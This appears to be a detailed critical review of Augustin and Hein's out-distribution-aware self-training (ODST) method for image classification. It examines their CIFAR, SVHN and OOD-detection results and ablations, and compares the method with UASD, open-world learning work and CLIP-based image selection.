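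The second is the gap between a classifier's error on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) to check whether classifiers had become too well adapted to the old test set, and the smallest gap they found was 4.1 points. Augustin and Hein report a gap of 2.82 points for ODST with ResNet-50 and call this significantly smaller. The comparison is unfair because they had used CIFAR-10.1 to set thresholds and to choose the best version of each network during training. Similarly small gaps also occur without ODST. Cubuk and colleagues had already measured a gap of 2.9 points, and the ordinary PyramidNet in Augustin and Hein's own results has a gap of 2.19 points.

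### Mistakes that test error doesn't measure

After three rounds, ST's ResNet-50 had a lower test error on CIFAR-10 than the classifier it started from (3.54% against 3.89%), but it labeled people as dogs and horses. Its OD-AUROC had dropped from 92.74 to 75.93, so in about a quarter of random pairs of an unrelated image and a test image, the unrelated one got the higher confidence. ST-OT also labeled plates as cats and chemical structures as deer. On CIFAR-100, ST labeled cooked food as crabs, probably because some of the labeled crabs are on plates.

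Augustin and Hein call this shift "particularly bad regarding AI safety". There is good evidence that it can go unnoticed if only test error is measured. OD-AUROC fell for both baselines, with both networks and on both datasets, and with ResNet-50 it fell even in the rounds where test error improved.

The same numbers are weaker evidence that ODST's rounds teach a network to recognize unrelated images. Most of the advantage existed before any self-training, since ODST's first ResNet-50 teacher scored 98.95 on CIFAR-10 and ST's scored 92.74. After three rounds, ODST scored 98.98. On CIFAR-100 with PyramidNet, its score fell from 95.16 to 94.45. The network gets this ability from outlier exposure, and ODST mostly preserves it during self-training, while ST doesn't.

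The OOD test is also a little too easy. The CIFAR-10 experiments used CIFAR-100 (without two classes) both to set the threshold for rejecting unrelated images and as one of the five OOD test sets. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) avoids this overlap by keeping the OOD images for training, validation and testing strictly separate. The effect is probably small here, because the thresholds only influence which images ODST selects, and the other four test sets were not used to set them.

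### Which images got through

Augustin and Hein's counts show that most of the pool is much easier to reject than the validation images used to set the out-distribution threshold. In the first round, the method accepted only 8,308 images as frogs. Even if none of them were frogs, the false-positive rate would be about 0.01%, far below the 0.2% that the threshold allows on the validation images.

The threshold mattered much less for common classes. With ODST's first teacher, 345,636 images passed the threshold as cars, and the method selected the 25,000 with the highest confidence. How many of those were cars depended almost entirely on how well the teacher ranked the images.

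Across all ten classes, about 900,000 images passed ODST's thresholds in the first round. This is close to the rough estimate of 800,000 relevant images in the pool, though they may not be the same images. With ST, 5.25 million passed, so the great majority must have been wrong. A strict threshold can't make up for a bad ranking. By the third round, ST-OT accepted only 3,302 images as frogs and 11,460 as birds, far fewer than ODST, but the images it selected still looked much worse.

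Augustin and Hein say that ODST uses up to 15 times as many selected images as labeled ones, but this figure counts repeats. The third CIFAR-10 round had about 554,000 different images, or 11 for each labeled one, and each frog image appeared six or seven times on average. Repetition was more extreme in CIFAR-100, where only two images were accepted as otters in the third round. By the paper's balancing rule, each would appear more than 3,000 times, alongside 450 labeled otters.

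Nobody counted how many of the selected images were right. The selections were judged by looking at random samples, and the main comparison shows only images that one method chose and the other didn't, which exaggerates the difference. ODST's selections also look far better in the appendix's unrestricted samples, with exceptions such as "worm".

### Which parts of the method matter

In one ablation, Augustin and Hein skipped the first two rounds and had the first teacher select the full third-round number of images. On CIFAR-10 this worked about as well as three rounds, with an error of 1.97% instead of 1.88%. The single round also did better on damaged images and on OD-AUROC, and took far less computation. (The paper's table for this comparison gives second-round values for two of the three-round model's scores, but the correct values lead to the same conclusion.) On CIFAR-100 the single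 round had an error of 16.15%, against 14.86% for three rounds. That was slightly worse than ODST's normal first round, which uses a third as many images per class. Starting with fewer images seems to help when the first teacher makes more mistakes.

The other ablation changed the labels of the unselected images. These are the third-round errors:

- With averaged labels, 1.88% on CIFAR-10 and 14.86% on CIFAR-100.
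- With the teacher's prediction unchanged, 2.40% and 15.58%.
- With uniform labels, 2.73% and 17.77%.

The first round is the most informative because all three versions start from the same teacher and therefore select the same images. On CIFAR-100, averaged labels lowered the error by 4.11 points in that round, and uniform labels lowered it by 1.75. More than half of the gain therefore depended on class information attached to images that ODST had *not* selected, compared with about a third on CIFAR-10. A good deal of the improvement seems to come from the student copying softened predictions on the other 79 million images, although the paper presents careful selection as central to the method.

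The comparison with Carmon and colleagues supports the same conclusion. To make classifiers resistant to deliberately manipulated images, they had selected 500,000 images from the same collection. They used a classifier with an eleventh class for "not CIFAR-10" and took its top 50,000 images for each of the ten real classes. They noticed many images wrongly classified as frogs or deer but chose not to tune the selector, partly because including some irrelevant data seemed more realistic. They still estimated that 90–95% of the selected images were relevant.

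Augustin and Hein trained a ResNet-50 on this set and got an error of 3.18%, against 2.01% for ODST's second round, which has the same limit per class. They take this as evidence in ODST's favor. But ST's second round, with a much dirtier selection, reached 3.20%, so a cleaner set of images alone seems to have made little difference to test error, though the runs may have differed in other ways, such as their pseudo-labels. The paper doesn't include the obvious experiment of training an ordinary student on only ODST's selected images. It also doesn't include a run without the calibration step or report any calibration error, so it is unclear how much that step contributes.

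### House numbers

For the SVHN experiment, the researchers mixed 521,000 house-number images, with their labels removed, into the pool, so they knew which images were relevant. These made up 0.65% of the total. The labeled set had about 73,000 images. For comparison, the researchers also ran a closed-world version of self-training on only the same 521,000 unlabeled images.

ODST's error fell from 1.94% to 1.36% over three rounds, while the error of closed-world self-training fell from 2.03% to 1.52%. A network trained with all the true labels reached 1.24%. ODST found 502,000 of the 521,000 hidden images. Only 5.9% of its third-round selection came from Tiny Images, and many of those images also showed digits.

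This is the paper's best evidence that ODST can find a small set of useful images in a huge pool, but it is an easy case. Few images in Tiny Images look like close-up photographs of house numbers, and the house-number photographs come from a different source, so a network could tell them apart by style as well as by content. Carmon and colleagues also describe the additional SVHN images as easier than the standard training set. CIFAR-10's images, by contrast, came from Tiny Images itself, and nobody knows how many useful images ODST missed in that experiment.

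## Where does the paper stand in open-world learning?

Researchers use "open world" for at least three different problems, and ODST addresses only one of them.

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) defined open-world recognition as a task in which a classifier already in use has to detect inputs that belong to none of its classes. People label some of these inputs, and the classifier learns them as new classes without being retrained from scratch. For example, a wildlife camera trained to recognize ten species would flag an animal from an eleventh, and would recognize that species after a biologist named it.

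In open-set semi-supervised learning, the list of classes is fixed, and the aim is to train a better classifier for those classes using unlabeled data that also contains unrelated images. ODST addresses this setting, which Oliver and colleagues tested in 2018.

Class discovery goes further. Cao and colleagues' ORCA (2022) must recognize the known classes in an unlabeled collection and sort the remaining images into new, unnamed classes. They call this "open-world semi-supervised learning", so it is easily confused with ODST's problem. Rizve and colleagues (2022) use the same term for OpenLDN, which also looks for new classes.

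ODST does not discover new classes. Its selection for "truck" included some trains and buses, which a class-discovery method should ideally put in separate groups. Augustin and Hein also leave open-set recognition, the task of rejecting unknown inputs, outside the paper's scope, although low confidence on unfamiliar images is a step toward it.

### UASD, the closest earlier method

The most useful comparison is with Uncertainty-Aware Self-Distillation (UASD), which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*. UASD has no separate teacher. A single network learns from the average of its own earlier predictions. If p(y|x; θⱼ) is the probability that the network gave to class y for image x at epoch j, the soft label at epoch t is

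$$q_t(y|x)=\frac1t\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}p(y|x;\theta_j)$$

Averaging predictions across epochs lowers the confidence on images whose predicted class keeps changing. Suppose a classifier for six animals gives a picture of a lamp 90% for "horse" in one epoch, "dog" in the next and "deer" in the third, each time spreading the rest evenly over the other classes. The highest average is only about 31%. An image that gets 90% for "horse" every time keeps its 90%, whether it shows a real horse or is a portrait that the network consistently misclassifies.

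UASD then discards every unlabeled image whose averaged confidence is below the mean confidence on labeled validation images, which is recomputed each epoch. This threshold can be set without images known to be unrelated, but it also excludes many relevant images, since some of the validation images fall below the mean too. The remaining images add a second term to the training loss, whose weight rises gradually because the early averages are unreliable.

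Chen and colleagues tested UASD on the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 400 labels per class, and in three harder settings with 100 labels per class. In two of these, half of the unlabeled classes were unrelated. The third used labeled images from CIFAR-100 and unlabeled images from Tiny ImageNet, with a mismatch of 86.5%. The table gives the test errors in the harder settings, averaged over five runs.

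| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet as the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 39.79% | 61.64% | 48.31% |
| Pseudo-labeling | 43.30% | 62.41% | 53.3% |
| Mean Teacher | 40.98% | 60.54% | 49.67% |
| SWA | 37.66% | 57.97% | 44.61% |
| UASD | 35.93% | 57.15% | 42.83% |

UASD had the lowest error each time. However, SWA, which averages the network's weights during training and has no filter for unrelated images, achieved 55% to 82% of UASD's improvement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from some form of averaging.

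In both UASD and ODST, the labels matter at least as much as the filter. In UASD's ablation on CIFAR-10, removing the filter raised the error, but it stayed in what Chen and colleagues call a reasonable range. Replacing the soft labels with hard ones, which put all their weight on the top class, raised the error much more, and making both changes raised it most. ODST's results also depended heavily on how it labeled the images it had *not* selected.

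### How the two methods differ

| | UASD | ODST |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images per class | 400 for six classes, 100 in the larger tests | 5,000 for CIFAR-10, 450 for CIFAR-100 |
| Unrelated images for each relevant one | About 1 in two of the larger tests, about 6 in the third | About 100 for CIFAR-10 |
| Separate set of known unrelated images | Not needed | Needed to set the selection thresholds |

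These differences make it hard to say which method is better. The 2020 ODST paper didn't include UASD in its experiments, and each method might do badly in the other's setting.

With few labels, ODST's problem would be its first teacher. Outlier exposure with Tiny Images did badly when Bitterwolf and colleagues tested it with 500 labels per class, slightly more than UASD had. A teacher that poor would be unlikely to rank the pool well.

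UASD would have trouble with ODST's pool because so many of the images are unrelated. If its filter let through one unrelated image in a hundred, it would add about 6 wrong images for every 100 relevant ones in UASD's hardest test, but about 100 at ODST's ratio. UASD sets its threshold using only images from the known classes, so the threshold would not adjust to the higher ratio. Averaging predictions would also take a lot of computation. UASD worked best with more than 1,000 predictions per image, which means more than 79 billion predictions for 79 million images, while an ODST teacher labels the pool once per round.

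ODST needs a set of images known to be unrelated to its classes, which is a real but limited drawback. The set only has to be large enough to estimate a threshold for each class, and the pool needs no checking. Augustin and Hein could adapt existing datasets, but someone with an unusual set of classes might have to check thousands of images by hand.

Augustin and Hein briefly dismiss UASD and two other methods from 2020. They write that these methods either work only with few labels or get much worse once unrelated images outnumber labeled ones. The first criticism is fair to UASD, at least as a description of its tests, but the second doesn't fit its results. In the Tiny ImageNet test, UASD lowered the error by 5.48 points with 10,000 labeled images and a pool that contained about 86,500 unrelated ones, if the pool was that dataset's whole training set.

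An experiment from 2019 is closer to ODST's setting. Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues, whose weight averaging is the SWA in the table above, used weak labels to choose 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images and added them to the full labeled training set of CIFAR-100. Augustin and Hein describe the gain as less than 0.6 points in one passage and as 1.17 points, for a 13-layer network, in another. A 26-layer ResNet got worse. ODST used no weak labels, and its ResNet-50 was 4.45 points better than an ordinary classifier. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ODST was a substantial advance for people who already had a medium-sized labeled dataset.

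Chen and colleagues reported error both at the point of lowest validation error and as the median of the last 20 epochs. UASD's results were about the same either way, while the other methods did worse on the second measure because they deteriorated late in training. Reporting only the lowest point can hide that deterioration. But both measures cover only the known classes, and in August 2026 *C-Score* was still examining what accuracy misses when the pool is contaminated.

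### What became of the paper

ODST never appeared at a major conference. Hein's group at the University of Tübingen lists it among its workshop papers and preprints for 2021, with the note "available on arxiv". The bibliography site CSAuthors also lists only the 2020 preprint of ODST on its page *Maximilian Augustin*, which covers papers up to 2025.

A revised version, *The Needle in the haystack* (2021), claimed gains from a pool with about 2% relevant images, roughly twice the share implied by the original paper's ratio for CIFAR-10. ICLR 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected it. The GitHub user fedebotu (2021), in *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2022 OpenReview Data*, recorded its ratings as 5, 8, 5, 3 and 5. On that year's scale, a 5 meant just below the threshold for acceptance and an 8 meant a clear accept. The average of 5.2 was slightly above the 4.94 for all submissions.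 The ratings may have changed after fedebotu collected them.

Rejection with scores like these is weak evidence against a method. fedebotu's list shows that the conference accepted *VICReg*, now a well-known method for learning from unlabeled images, with an average score of 5.25, and rejected *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, another paper on ODST's problem, with the same average.

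Hein's group kept publishing on OOD detection after ODST, including *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* at ICML 2022 and *Mahalanobis++* at ICML 2025. None of the group's titles since ODST contains the term "self-training".

### Exclude unrelated images or learn from them?

Later researchers disagree about what to do with the images that a selection step rejects. UASD drops them. The argument for dropping them is that an unrelated image belongs to none of the known classes, so any training signal based on those classes risks teaching the model a mistake.

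The opposite view is that a picture of a lamp can still help a network learn about edges, textures and shapes, as long as the network isn't trained to classify it as a horse. Wallin and colleagues took this approach in *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision* (2023). In self-supervision, a network learns from images without class labels, for instance by producing similar internal descriptions of two distorted copies of one picture. They could therefore apply it to every unlabeled image, but they still tried to identify the relevant ones, because only those should get pseudo-labels.

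ODST falls between these positions because it trains on the unselected images with softened class labels. If the teacher classifies a portrait as a horse with high confidence, the portrait still gets a label that favors "horse". Self-supervision would avoid this problem but would also lose the direct information about which known class an image resembles.

ODST's ablation can't settle the disagreement, because the unselected images included relevant ones that had missed the thresholds. UASD's CIFAR-10 test at 100% mismatch avoids this problem, because its pool contained no relevant images. UASD still did better there than the other semi-supervised methods. That is good evidence that it limits the harm from unrelated images, but it doesn't show that the images are useful, because the methods it beat are harmed by them.

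Katz-Samuels and colleagues also used mixed data in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022), but to train a better detector of unrelated images. They objected that earlier methods assume the outside images contain nothing from the known classes. Their "wild" data is the mixture of known-class and unrelated images that a classifier receives in use. They train the network to reject as much of this mixture as possible while limiting how often the detector rejects labeled images and how often the classifier gets their class wrong. Rejecting everything would exceed the first limit, so the network has to learn what distinguishes the unrelated images.

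ODST had already dropped the same assumption in 2020. Its first teacher loses confidence on relevant images, whereas Katz-Samuels and colleagues limit how many labeled images the detector can reject. A detector trained their way might make a good first teacher for ODST. It would not replace the later rounds, because it doesn't use the relevant images in the mixture to learn more about the classes.

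### Larger problems

ODST's first teacher depends on outlier exposure, which may not work as well with larger images and more classes. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), Wang, Vaze and Han found that outlier exposure was the best method on the usual small benchmarks but did not perform well at larger scale.

The implications for ODST are mixed. ODST's teacher selects images from the same pool on which it trained, which should make selection easier than general OOD detection, where a detector may meet images unlike any in its training data. ODST's results also show no loss of advantage between 10 and 100 classes. With ResNet-50, outlier exposure raised OD-AUROC by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.9 on CIFAR-100, although the OOD test sets differed.

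Accuracy is a bigger concern. ODST's first teacher made more errors than an ordinary classifier in three of the four combinations of network and dataset, including both with CIFAR-100. Self-training more than made up for this, but Augustin and Hein never tried more than 100 classes or images larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so it would be risky to assume that ODST works on a problem the size of ImageNet.

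### Searching the pool with words

Vision-language models have since provided another way to find relevant images. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million images paired with text. It can score how well a picture matches "a photo of a frog" without any labeled frogs from CIFAR-10. It can also compare the picture with descriptions outside CIFAR-10's ten classes, so a portrait could match "a photo of a woman" better than "a photo of a horse". ODST's teacher has to divide its probability among the ten classes, even when all of them are wrong.

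Selecting images with a fixed model of this type would also stop each teacher from passing its mistakes to the next. The selection would still need a threshold, and a model trained on larger images could perform poorly on the tiny ones in ODST's pool.

ODST is hard to compare fairly with CLIP because ODST's networks learned everything from CIFAR labels and unlabeled images, while CLIP had already seen a huge number of captioned pictures, probably including many frogs and trucks. For common classes like these, someone with access to CLIP could use it as the classifier and skip the search for relevant unlabeled images, unless they needed a smaller or more accurate network. ODST's approach makes more sense for classes that captions seldom describe, such as faults in a particular machine part, where a few thousand labeled images may define the classes better than words.
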